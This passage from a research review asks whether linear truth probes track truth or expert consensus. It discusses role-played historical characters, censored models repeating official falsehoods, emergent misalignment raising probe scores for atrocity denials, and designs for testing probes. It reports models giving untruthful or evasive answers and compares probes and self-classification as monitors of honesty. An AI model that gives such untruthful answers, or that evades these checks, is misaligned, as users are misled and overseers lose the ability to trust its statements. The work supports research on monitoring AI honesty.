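The truth probe's scores are more informative. They averaged +0.41 for truths the characters accepted, −0.97 for falsehoods they rejected and −1.10 for falsehoods they believed. The believed falsehoods therefore scored slightly lower than the rejected ones, whereas a probe that tracked the expert opinion of the time would have scored the believed falsehoods about as high as the accepted truths.

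The once-rejected truths, such as continental drift, correspond to Snow's claim about contaminated water. The truth probe scored them only 0.24 lower than truths the characters accepted, and with 15 characters that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). This comparison is less reliable because the two sets of truths cover different topics.

It is less clear what the probe for past endorsement was detecting. The instructions for writing rejected falsehoods called for a mix that included fabricated historical claims, while the believed falsehoods were meant to be real theories and misconceptions of the period. The probe could therefore have done well by recognising famous discarded theories. Some labels may also be wrong, because the instructions for Darwin's believed falsehoods gave phlogiston as an example, and chemists had largely abandoned that theory before he was born.

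Fame may explain part of the difference, but the truth probe scored theories like the aether no higher than newly invented claims, even though far more texts discuss the aether. The probe was evidently not measuring how often texts mention a claim. It could still have been measuring how often they endorse it, because most modern texts that mention the aether say that it does not exist.

### Playing a character who believes the claim

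Sturgeon and colleagues then tested whether playing a character changes the truth probe's readings. They used four methods:

- a system prompt describing the character's period, style and knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the prompt;
- light fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer the character's answers to its own usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character.

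When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, Llama answered in character 100 percent of the time with the system prompt and 98 percent after the light fine-tuning. To compare readings between models, the researchers rescaled the truth probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. Light fine-tuning raised the score for falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. Truths the character accepted scored 0.86. The believed falsehoods must therefore have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements, so the probe was already less decisive about historical claims before the fine-tuning.

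The role did affect the readings somewhat. With the original model's probe, before rescaling, both prompting and light fine-tuning raised the readings for falsehoods the character believed by about 0.9 points relative to those the character rejected, and the shift was positive for all 15 characters. But a probe retrained on the lightly fine-tuned model and rescaled showed no such shift (−0.03). Part of the effect may also come from a general historical setting. In one version of the test, facts about the wrong historical people moved Llama's readings by 0.67 points, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right person. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

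Open Character Training changed the models more. In Llama, it raised the rescaled probe's scores for once-believed falsehoods by 0.20 relative to rejected falsehoods, and lowered its scores for once-rejected truths by 0.15 relative to accepted truths. It also changed the truth direction, which had a cosine of only 0.40 with the original. The original model's probe showed a rise of only 0.04 for the once-believed falsehoods and did not confirm the fall for the once-rejected truths. To check whether the retrained probe was just detecting claims typical of the period, the researchers removed the direction for past endorsement from the activations. This left 61 percent of the shift in Llama and 78 percent of Qwen's corresponding shift of 0.09.

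The models behaved similarly on two of the belief-depth tests that Slocum and colleagues developed. When a user challenged a believed falsehood, Llama defended it 14 percent of the time after light fine-tuning and 62 percent after Open Character Training. It used the falsehoods in later reasoning 34 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. In one exchange, the lightly trained Darwin asserted that the aether exists, then withdrew the claim in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist".

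The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Because this appeals to authority, a model might back down out of deference, whatever it believed before. Deference can't be the whole explanation, because the lightly trained models defended 65 percent of true claims against the same challenge. But they could have done this by recalling which claims today's experts actually dispute. The test shows that the models did not fully adopt the character's views, but it doesn't show whether they relied on a belief about the facts or on knowledge of modern expert opinion.

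Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama this way and applied the truth probe to false statements about history. On the rescaled probe, scores rose by 0.29 for denials of documented atrocities and by 0.01 for ordinary false facts. On the original model's probe, scores for the denials rose by 0.48.

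The medical training data presumably contained no testimony about the Holocaust, so neither the facts nor the model's evidence of what historians think had changed. If the probe tracked only the model's record of expert opinion, its reading should have stayed the same. The change suggests that the probe responds at least partly to what the model itself believes or to the role it has taken on. The reading also rose by 0.27 for statements praising the perpetrators of atrocities, but a statement such as "Stalin was a great leader" is partly a value judgement, so the probe may have been detecting approval in these cases.

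Prompts alone reversed the readings in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested. The readings also reversed when the model wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness, so replaying another model's words was not the cause. The difference may arise because their conversations had the model assert particular claims about consciousness or chakras, whereas the Darwin prompt describes a Victorian naturalist but doesn't mention the aether. Repeated assertions about a subject may change the readings for that subject, while a general role leaves most readings unchanged.

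### Official positions

A model usually takes on a historical character's views as a role for one conversation, but some models repeat an authority's false claims in their normal answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied open models from Chinese developers, which often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects or give the government's account of them. The main experiments used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

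The test had 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the treatment of Uyghurs and the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered especially badly, so the results don't show how often it gives false answers in general. Its answers contradicted at least one reference fact 37 percent of the time. But when it answered each question ten times, it stated 69 percent of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. Casademunt and colleagues also showed that much more of the suppressed knowledge can be brought out.

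They then tested three ways of detecting untruthful answers. In *classification*, the model judged one of its own answers as though another model had written it. In *confession*, it answered a follow-up question about whether its last response was inaccurate or biased. The third method was a linear probe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers that a method flags and the share of truthful answers that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50 percent.

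| Model | Method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Classification | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Classification | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Confession | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

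GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, reached 91.8 percent on the first model's answers and 96.3 percent on the second's. Qwen3-32B could therefore classify its own answers almost as well as an outside model. The smaller model's figures for truthful answers are imprecise because, judging by the percentages, there were only about 31 such answers.

These results distinguish what a model says from the information it can use to judge its answer, but they are less clear about what it believes. The classification prompt asked whether an answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive, so a model could reject an answer as evasive without representing any statement in it as false. The experiment could also count an answer as untruthful for leaving out most of the facts, even if it contradicted none of them.

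A model might also have learned two accounts of Tiananmen Square, one from official sources and one from foreign reporting, and use whichever suits the question. It may use the foreign account when judging another model's answer for bias and the official one when answering a user. This would fit the smaller model's results, which were good when the answer seemed to be someone else's but worse than chance when the model was asked to confess. If the model relies on both accounts, it isn't obvious which one counts as its belief.

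The probe should be less sensitive to how the question is phrased, but it is unclear what it learned. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on 306 pairs in which the assistant made the same true statement, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate, so the probe never had to separate true statements from false ones during training. On common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.606 in the larger model and 0.527 in the smaller one, which is close to guessing.

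The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. It flagged 43 percent of the larger model's truthful answers about censored subjects, so the subject seems to have raised the score. Casademunt and colleagues take the probe's transfer to political answers as evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. The probe might also have responded to the defensive or evasive tone of many untruthful answers.

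Better probes have since produced much clearer results on the same questions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 150,000 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant made a statement it had reason to believe was false. Most of the false statements contradicted something earlier in the conversation. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on political falsehoods in all but the smallest of the six models tested. On the larger Qwen models, every probe improved when it compared the activations after two scripted replies, "Yes" and "No", to a follow-up question about the answer.

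Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated above 90 or below 10 on a 0-to-100 deception scale, which removed the mixed and ambiguous ones. The most deceptive answers may also sound the most like official statements. To distinguish falsehood from official style, researchers would need true government claims written in the same style as the false ones.

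Some models seem to represent an official viewpoint separately. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) broke the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into features, some shared and some reserved for one model. One Qwen-only feature corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering along it could increase or decrease both censorship and alignment with the government in Qwen's answers on sensitive subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

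Such a feature could let a model give the official answer without changing its assessment of the facts. That would explain why a probe can still separate truthful from untruthful answers. Steering the feature changes the model's answers, but testing whether the model's assessment stays the same would require comparing a truth probe's readings before and after steering.

### Popular myths

The relevant experts correctly reject popular myths. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 statements about psychology were true or false. The statements came from a 2009 book in which psychologists debunk widespread beliefs, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality or that people with schizophrenia have multiple personalities.

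| Respondents | Myths accepted |
|---|---|
| Two groups of people in an earlier study | 63% and 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% |

The models' answers were therefore much closer to psychologists' views than to public opinion. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the training data may have contained more texts debunking the myths than supporting them, but they could not check this because most developers do not publish that data.

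The rest of the prompt also affected the answers. The models generally accepted more myths when the prompt began with "I truly believe" and fewer when it began with "I'm very sceptical of". The researchers then had a language model write a one-sided passage supporting each myth and added it to the prompt. With these passages, Llama 3.3 accepted 65 percent of the myths, Gemini 51 percent, GPT-4o 41 percent and Llama 4 only 4 percent. With passages arguing against the myths, GPT-4o accepted 8 percent and the other three models accepted none. Models can evidently argue for popular beliefs as well as for expert views, and their answers may depend on which argument the prompt contains.

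Koopman and Zuccon did not examine activations, so their results describe models' answers, not what a truth probe would detect. The closest probing evidence is Haller and colleagues' result on TruthfulQA, but there the experts are also correct.

Some of the 50 labels are open to dispute. The list includes "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" as a myth, although a psychologist could reasonably say that psychiatric labels sometimes do both. A model that scores 8 percent accepted only four statements, so one or two questionable labels could account for much of its score.

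### Today's experts supply the correct answers

A signal for present-day expert consensus could produce all of these results. It would mark continental drift as true, and it would mark as false the aether theory, the claim that people use 10 percent of their brains, and a government's account of Tiananmen Square where outside historians contradict it. These cases can separate truth from past, official or popular opinion, but not from current expert opinion.

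Most of the labels in these studies are probably correct, but in each case the researchers decided which claims were true by consulting sources that present-day experts or uncensored writers had shaped. Sturgeon and colleagues' instructions define a false statement as one that contradicts modern scientific or historical consensus. Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini, kept only those that appeared in at least three of 20 answers to the same question, and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. Hollinsworth and colleagues relied on the judgement of a Claude model, and Koopman and Zuccon on a book by psychologists.

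Uncensored models can also be biased. In the same comparison that found the Communist Party feature in Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and steering along it made Llama assert that the United States is superior. If researchers use American models to label what is true, a probe could match the labels by tracking views common in English-language sources. This matters little for questions like whether Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, but it matters more for questions about motives or responsibility.

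These cases also don't separate truth from the model's belief very well. Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical claims partly because models can reliably give the modern answers, so the facts, the model's usual belief and current consensus coincide, and only the historical character disagrees.

One of the 50 myths is that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stress and excess acid. Medical opinion gradually changed after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium that causes many ulcers. On a similar test written in 1980, a model would probably have lost points for rejecting the claim, so the answer marked correct depends on when the answer key was written. Yet by about 1960 the Greek doctor John Lykoudis was already treating ulcer patients with antibiotics. A model trained only on texts from before 1980 could have been exposed to both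 the consensus and some of the evidence against it, but not to the later discovery that settled the matter.

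## Tests in which expert consensus and evidence diverge

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a truth probe tracks the facts or current expert opinion when the two differ. The closest attempt is *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), which searched 22 open models for a signal of how strong the evidence was for each of 45,134 clinical claims. The claims included 395 medical reversals, which are once-standard practices that later trials overturned. Tayebi Arasteh labelled these as false claims with strong apparent support, a combination that ordinary truth datasets lack.

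The direction for evidence strength was at right angles to the truth direction and predicted truth no better than chance. However, these data can't show that the models represent the two separately, because nearly all the weak-evidence claims in the balanced set used for this comparison came from one collection of trial results, and the strong-evidence claims came from elsewhere. A probe could therefore identify evidence strength from the source alone. Among the strong-evidence claims, most of the true ones were short statements about community health programmes, while the reversals had a median length of 130 words.

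The reversal texts also include the result that overturned the practice. One says that the World Health Organization advocated storing pesticides in lockable boxes, then describes a trial in which the boxes did not reduce poisonings. The study labels this text false, although its account of the trial is true.

A better test needs short claims on which experts and the evidence disagree, and a model that had access to the evidence. Without the evidence, the model's best option was to believe the experts. A probe that agreed with the experts could then be reading the model's belief correctly, so a "wrong" reading would show nothing about consensus. Four sources of conflicting items differ mainly in how well they meet this condition:

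| Source of items | Could the model have learned or derived the truth? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical practices that trials contradicted | Yes, if its training text covered the trials | Guidelines usually change too, which ends the conflict |
| Conjectures that experts believed until 2026 | It could not have learned it, and could hardly have derived it | A wrong reading is uninformative unless the model gets the proof |
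| Models trained only on old texts | For some claims | Later knowledge leaks in, and the models are weak |
| Small models trained in an artificial world | Yes, if the designers include evidence | The results may not carry over to large models |

### Medical practices that trials contradicted

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials and found 396 in which an established practice did no better than an older or simpler alternative. For example, national stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those who did not. The stockings also caused more adverse events.

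A large model's training data probably includes reports of such trials, but it probably also includes the revised guidelines, in which case consensus and truth agree again. The useful test items are practices that guidelines still recommend despite the trial, or whose guidelines changed only after the model's training data ends. The catalogue often describes what guidelines recommended before a trial, so researchers would have to check what each guideline said afterwards.

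A model's training cutoff is only a rough guide to which recommendations it has learned. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from old and new versions of clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B chose the current one 55 percent of the time and the outdated one 25 percent. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping at the training cutoff. Researchers should therefore ask the model separately what current guidelines recommend and what the trials found.

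The truth labels need care as well, because a trial that finds no clear benefit doesn't prove there is none. One of the 396 reversals concerns yearly mammograms from about age 40. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower in the screened group, but the margin of error ran from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher, so "Mammograms before 50 do not prevent deaths" would be a poor test item. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no systematic review. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists another 64 from cancer medicine, but 41 of these have no meta-analysis.

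A single document is not enough to establish what experts believe. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), language models judged each scientific claim using one abstract that experts had selected for it. Their verdicts matched the scientific consensus only 60.3 percent of the time. Some of the errors may have come from the models rather than the abstracts, but a researcher who relied on a single paper or guideline could easily mislabel a test item. It would be safer to record the positions of several medical bodies at a stated date and drop the claims on which they disagree.

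Reversals mostly provide false claims that experts endorsed. The test also needs true claims that experts rejected, and these should not all contain the word "not". For example, American and British obstetricians' colleges supported immediate delivery for women whose waters break after 34 weeks of pregnancy but before labour starts. A trial and a later review then found that waiting was at least as safe for the baby. The claim "Waiting is at least as safe for the baby as immediate delivery" was therefore true while leading authorities favoured immediate delivery, and it does not contain "not".

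### Conjectures that experts believed until 2026

Mathematics has clearer answers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Under the hypothesis, any method that always solves 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists assumed this in many results until an OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). That month, OpenAI also published an algorithm that multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Most specialists had believed this was impossible, as the mathematician David Harvey explains in a note on the algorithm from the same month.

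A model trained in 2025 could not have learned either result from its training text. It could in principle have derived them, since they follow from mathematics already known, but specialists had tried and failed for decades. If a probe on such a model classifies the Exponential Time Hypothesis as true, the probe could be tracking expert opinion or the model's own reasonable belief. Burns's 50/50 test would not distinguish the two either, because experts had a firm view.

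The conjectures are more useful if the model is given the proof. Other researchers posted simpler refutations within days, so an older model could work through one in its prompt and then judge the hypothesis. A second prompt would contain the same argument with one essential step broken. If only the correct proof lowers the probe's reading, the probe is responding to the model's assessment of the argument. If both lower it equally, the probe may be responding to the claim that somebody has refuted the hypothesis, or the model may have missed the error. Asking the model to find the broken step would help distinguish these explanations.

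An AI company could run a stronger version of this test on a model that can find a refutation itself. It could compare the readings for the hypothesis before and after the model works out the algorithm, with no expert in the prompt to defer to. Two conjectures are far too few for statistical analysis, so these would be case studies.

### Models trained only on old texts

A model trained only on old texts learns the mistakes of that period's experts without the later corrections. The largest such model described so far is the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on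 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913.

Whether such a model could have derived the truth depends on the claim. By 1930 the geophysicist Alfred Wegener had published extensive evidence for continental drift, such as matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, but most geologists rejected the theory. Talkie could have learned both the evidence and the geologists' view. Most astronomers of the time believed that Mercury always keeps the same side towards the Sun. Radar measurements in 1965 showed that it doesn't, but a reader in 1930 had no good reason to doubt the astronomers. If a probe on Talkie classifies this claim as true, the result doesn't show whether the probe tracks consensus or Talkie's own belief.

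Claims like the one about Mercury are still useful for detecting leaks. If the model assigns a high probability to the modern answer, it probably learned that answer from a later text. Such text can get into the training data because old books often contain later prefaces or footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Talkie's developers found that information about the Second World War and the United Nations had got past their filters, and Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly identifies the US president in 1936. A leaked sentence about plate tectonics could make a model appear to have evaluated Wegener's evidence for itself.

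Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts, and measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on old texts assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed comparatively little with the date. This is evidence that the cutoff holds in general, but it can't rule out that later information about a particular scientific theory leaked into the training text. Researchers would therefore also need to search that text for each claim in the test.

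The models' limited ability is a more serious obstacle. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 percent and Talkie 35.6 percent, while guessing would give about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6 percent. A model at this level might fail to connect the fossil evidence Wegener cited with his conclusion even if its training text contained both. Before interpreting a reading on continental drift, researchers should check that the model can draw similar conclusions on subjects where the experts were right.

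Talkie may have a suitable modern counterpart. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930, and Talkie did best when the scoring used the probabilities of the answers. The comparison also included "Talkie web 13B", which, judging by its name and size, appears to be a similar model trained on web pages. If so, researchers could give both models the same claims. A probe should give similar readings in both models for claims that experts still accept and different readings for claims on which expert opinion has since changed.

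### Artificial worlds with fallible authorities

Researchers can control all the evidence by inventing a world and training a model on it from scratch. Existing studies often use invented biographies. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) continued a model's pretraining on biographies of 1,000 people with conflicting information and 1,000 without. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), each fact about a person is independent of the others, which helps to separate recall from reasoning. Biographies with this independence are unsuitable here because a model cannot discover that someone's birthplace is wrong if every source repeats the mistake and no other fact bears on it.

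A suitable world would contain evidence that can contradict its authorities. Suppose it has 2,000 invented diseases, each spread through either water or air. A medical academy publishes a verdict on how each one spreads and is right about 1,600 of them. Separate case records describe what patients drank, whose air they shared and whether they fell ill, and these records always match the true cause. The 400 diseases the academy gets wrong are the conflicting items. The designers would leave out the case records for some of the 2,000 diseases, so that the model had only the academy's verdict.

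Before using a probe, the researchers would test whether the trained model can predict which new patients fall ill. If it predicts correctly for a disease that the academy got wrong, it has learned something about the true cause. The researchers could then train a truth probe on diseases that the academy got right and apply it to "This disease spreads through water" for diseases that the academy got wrong. A reading that matches the academy would be informative for diseases on which the model's predictions follow the case records, but not for diseases without records.

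The ratio of academy verdicts to case records needs to vary. If the verdicts always outnumbered the records, a probe might appear to track authority when it was tracking frequency. In Krestnikov's experiments, a model preferred a consistent false rule in 72 percent of comparisons when the rule accounted for 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent when it accounted for 80 percent. The academy also should not be the only source that writes formally, because *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting biographies tend to learn the version in the more formal text.

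The academy's mistakes should follow a theory in one version of the world and be random in another, because Krestnikov's models often failed to filter out consistent errors. This design shows most clearly what a model could have learned. But a small model trained on case records may not develop the general truth direction found in large ones, and a result from an invented academy might not apply to a model that has learned from real institutions.

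### Separating the influences on a probe's score

Once researchers have enough items, a regression can estimate how much each property contributes to a probe's score:

score = β₀ + β₁ × truth + β₂ × endorsement + β₃ × plausibility + β₄ × prestige + error

Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Endorsement is 1 if most relevant experts accepted the claim at the chosen date and 0 if they rejected it. Plausibility can be the average log-probability that the model assigns to the claim's tokens. For prestige, researchers would randomly attribute each claim to a high-ranking or low-ranking person. Each coefficient β estimates how much the score changes when its property increases by one unit and the others stay the same.

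In this made-up example, each cell contains equally many claims and plausibility and prestige are balanced across the cells:

| Average probe score | Experts endorsed it | Experts rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| **False** | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The effect of truth is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of endorsement is the average difference between the columns:

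truth = [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.35 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.275

endorsement = [(0.90 − 0.35) + (0.60 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.525

If each claim scores exactly its cell's average and the probe labels anything above 0.5 as true, it classifies every agreeing item correctly and every conflicting item incorrectly. True but rejected claims score 0.35, and false but endorsed ones score 0.60. A probe that responded only to endorsement would have the same accuracy, even though truth raises this probe's score by 0.275.

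Truth can be recovered from these scores by subtracting 0.525 from those of the endorsed claims. True claims then score 0.375 and 0.35, and false ones 0.075 and 0.10, so a threshold of 0.2 classifies all of them correctly. In practice, this correction requires knowing whether experts endorse each claim, or a second probe that can detect this.

Truth raises the score slightly more for claims that experts endorse (0.30) than for claims they reject (0.25). If that difference were large, the regression would need an interaction term between truth and endorsement, because a probe might separate true from false only among endorsed claims, and the average effect would not show this.

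The regression gives imprecise estimates on ordinary datasets because truth and endorsement nearly always coincide. If they agree on 95 percent of claims in a balanced set, their correlation *r* is 0.9. This multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − *r*²), or about 5.3, so researchers would need more than five times as many claims to get the same precision as with uncorrelated variables. Including equal numbers of claims for each of the four combinations of truth and endorsement avoids the problem.

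Several claims about one treatment are not independent evidence, so a study of truth probes could treat all the claims about one medical practice as a group when calculating uncertainty. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) grouped recommendations from the same guideline update in this way when analysing how models handle revised guidelines. Its regressions also adjusted for the length of the recommendations, the time between versions and the similarity of their wording.

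Researchers need a measure of plausibility that does not already include truth. A probe for likely text can also pick up information about truth, as Marks and Tegmark's likelihood control and *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) both showed, so including its score in the regression could remove part of the effect being studied. The probability of the text is a simpler measure, and researchers should report results with and without it.

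### Controls for negation, wording and later knowledge

Each claim should appear in an affirmative and a negated version, and the probe's reading should reverse between them. This check can reveal that a probe detects neither truth nor consensus, but it cannot separate the two. *Social Priors* (2026) used it on models fine-tuned to accept different fictional worlds. The study fitted a truth direction to the original Qwen3-32B model, then compared each fine-tuned model's readings for claims from its own world and from the other worlds. A probe that detected only familiar subjects would score claims from a model's own world higher even after negation, but a probe that detected truth should give lower readings to negated claims that contradict that world.

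Claims can also differ in wording between the cells. In *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with 68.9 percent accuracy. It had no access to the questions and used only six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

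| Benchmark | AUROC from six features of wording |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu, on medicine | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| TruthfulQA after cleaning (476 pairs) | 0.528 |

In HaluEval QA, the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so most of the wrong answers can be identified by length. To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the pattern. A new set of conflicting items could be cleaned the same way, but reversals are scarce, so it would be better to write the claims in matching wording from the start.

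Marks and Tegmark's datasets have less of this problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone and found that they did little better than chance on most of these datasets. A word-only classifier trained on number comparisons had an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish translations, compared with 0.97 for the published activation probes. But Tayebi Arasteh found that word statistics predicted evidence strength better than the models' activations did (an AUROC of 0.789 against a median of 0.718). A test of consensus should compare wording with activations for predicting both truth and endorsement.

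Contamination means that a model has learned how a conflict was resolved from text it was not supposed to have. If the model's training data is open, researchers can search the data for the later discovery by name. For other models, they can ask the model about the discovery and drop any item for which it gives details from after the cutoff. Contamination makes a truth signal look stronger on claims that experts once rejected, because the later consensus supports them.

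### A separate probe for consensus

A truth probe's scores are little evidence of whether the model also represents expert opinion. To test for that, researchers can train another probe on the same claims, labelled by whether experts endorsed them. Half the endorsed claims and half the rejected ones should be true, so that the new probe can't succeed by detecting truth. The new probe should also work on subjects left out of its training.

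The probe for past beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* is a partial precedent for a consensus probe, but it used only false claims. A consensus probe should also include true claims that experts rejected, and it should cover a few dates instead of one. For example, "Doctors recommend compression stockings after a stroke" can be true in one year and false in another while the effect of the stockings stays the same. Changing the year in the prompt should therefore change the reading of a probe for expert opinion but not the reading of a probe for the stockings' effect.

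These tests may be hard to run in practice. Guan and colleagues found that models recalled old guidelines with only 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on current ones. If a model cannot recall what a guideline said in 2005, a probe for the 2005 consensus will fail on that item. Researchers should therefore keep only items for which the model can state both the experts' position at the chosen date and the evidence against it.

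### Evidence of belief that does not come from the probe

A model may have learned the result of a trial and still believe the guideline it contradicts. If the probe's output then matches the expert view, the probe would be reading the model's belief correctly, so researchers need evidence of that belief that doesn't come from the probe.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a false belief is defective, but imagining something false is not. On their argument, a model that has only been pretrained might have no beliefs, because the purpose of its internal states is to predict text, even where a false picture of the world would predict it better. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make representing the truth the purpose of some of those states.

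This argument poses a problem for vintage models. Talkie's base version was not trained for truthfulness. Its chat version learned to follow instructions with a modern Claude model as judge, which its developers acknowledge introduced some anachronisms. Luo and colleagues avoided modern answers by building TypewriterLM's responses from words in old documents, but this rewards fidelity to those documents instead of truth. Researchers could compare readings from the base and chat versions, treating the chat results as possibly contaminated.

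In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four practical requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on subjects where the model is well informed, coherent across related claims, uniform across subjects, and used by the model when it acts. A representation of expert consensus could meet the first three on ordinary facts. The fourth is the most helpful for distinguishing belief from expert consensus, because acting on the evidence and acting on the experts' verdict can lead to different answers.

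Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models used false claims by asking them about consequences and causes and for rough numerical estimates. For compression stockings, a researcher might ask how many clots a hospital would prevent each year by giving them to 1,000 stroke patients. A model that believes the trial should answer few or none, while one that believes the old guideline should give a substantial number. This is a better question than whether the hospital should buy the stockings, because a model might recommend following a guideline for legal reasons while doubting that the treatment works.

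Researchers should ask the questions in several ways, without mentioning the trial or the guideline. They also need more than one measure, since in Tran's results the probe and the model's own judgement of its answer could diverge after a user objected. The most informative items are those where the model's estimates consistently follow the evidence but the model can also report that experts hold a different view. If a probe matches the experts' view on these items, it is not measuring the belief that the model uses in its estimates.

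### Four possible results

Researchers would apply an ordinary truth probe, trained on plain facts, to claims from all four cells. They would then train two new probes on equal numbers of claims from each cell, one to predict truth and the other to predict endorsement, and test these on new subjects. The combined results fall into four patterns:

| Result | Ordinary truth probe | New probes on new subjects |
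|---|---|---|
| Endorsement only | Large effect of endorsement, none of truth | The endorsement probe works and the truth probe has an AUROC near 0.5 |
| Two separate signals | Large effect of truth, none of endorsement | Both probes work, and each responds only to its own property |
| Both present, but the ordinary probe returns a mixture | Clear effects of both | Both probes work, and each responds mainly to its own property |
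| No stable signal | Effects change in size or sign between subjects or wordings | Neither probe works reliably |

The made-up example would fit the third pattern if the new probes could separate truth from endorsement. If the new truth probe failed, the rise in the ordinary probe's score with truth might come from wording or from a few unusual subjects.

Researchers need to define "none" before the experiment starts, because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance when there are too few claims. They might count any effect smaller than 0.10 as none. With *n* independent claims in each cell and a standard deviation *s* of the scores within a cell, the standard error of the truth or endorsement effect is *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 0.25, then 25 claims per cell give a 95 percent margin of about ±0.10, and 100 per cell give about ±0.05. An estimate of 0.02 would therefore support "none"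 with 100 claims per cell but not with 25, because the true effect could still be about 0.12.

The endorsement-only pattern is convincing only on items where the model's other answers follow the evidence. Even then, it shows only that linear probes can't find a representation of the truth. The model may still represent a trial's result in a more complicated form, as Christiano feared. More flexible probes might find it, but they would also be better at exploiting small differences in wording, so they would need the same controls.

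The pattern may also depend on the layer, since Mallen and colleagues' probes followed the truth more closely in the middle layers than in later ones. Researchers should choose the layer using items on which consensus and evidence agree, then use the same layer for items on which they conflict. If they searched all the layers for the largest truth effect, they could find an apparent truth signal by chance.

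## What each result would mean for honesty oversight

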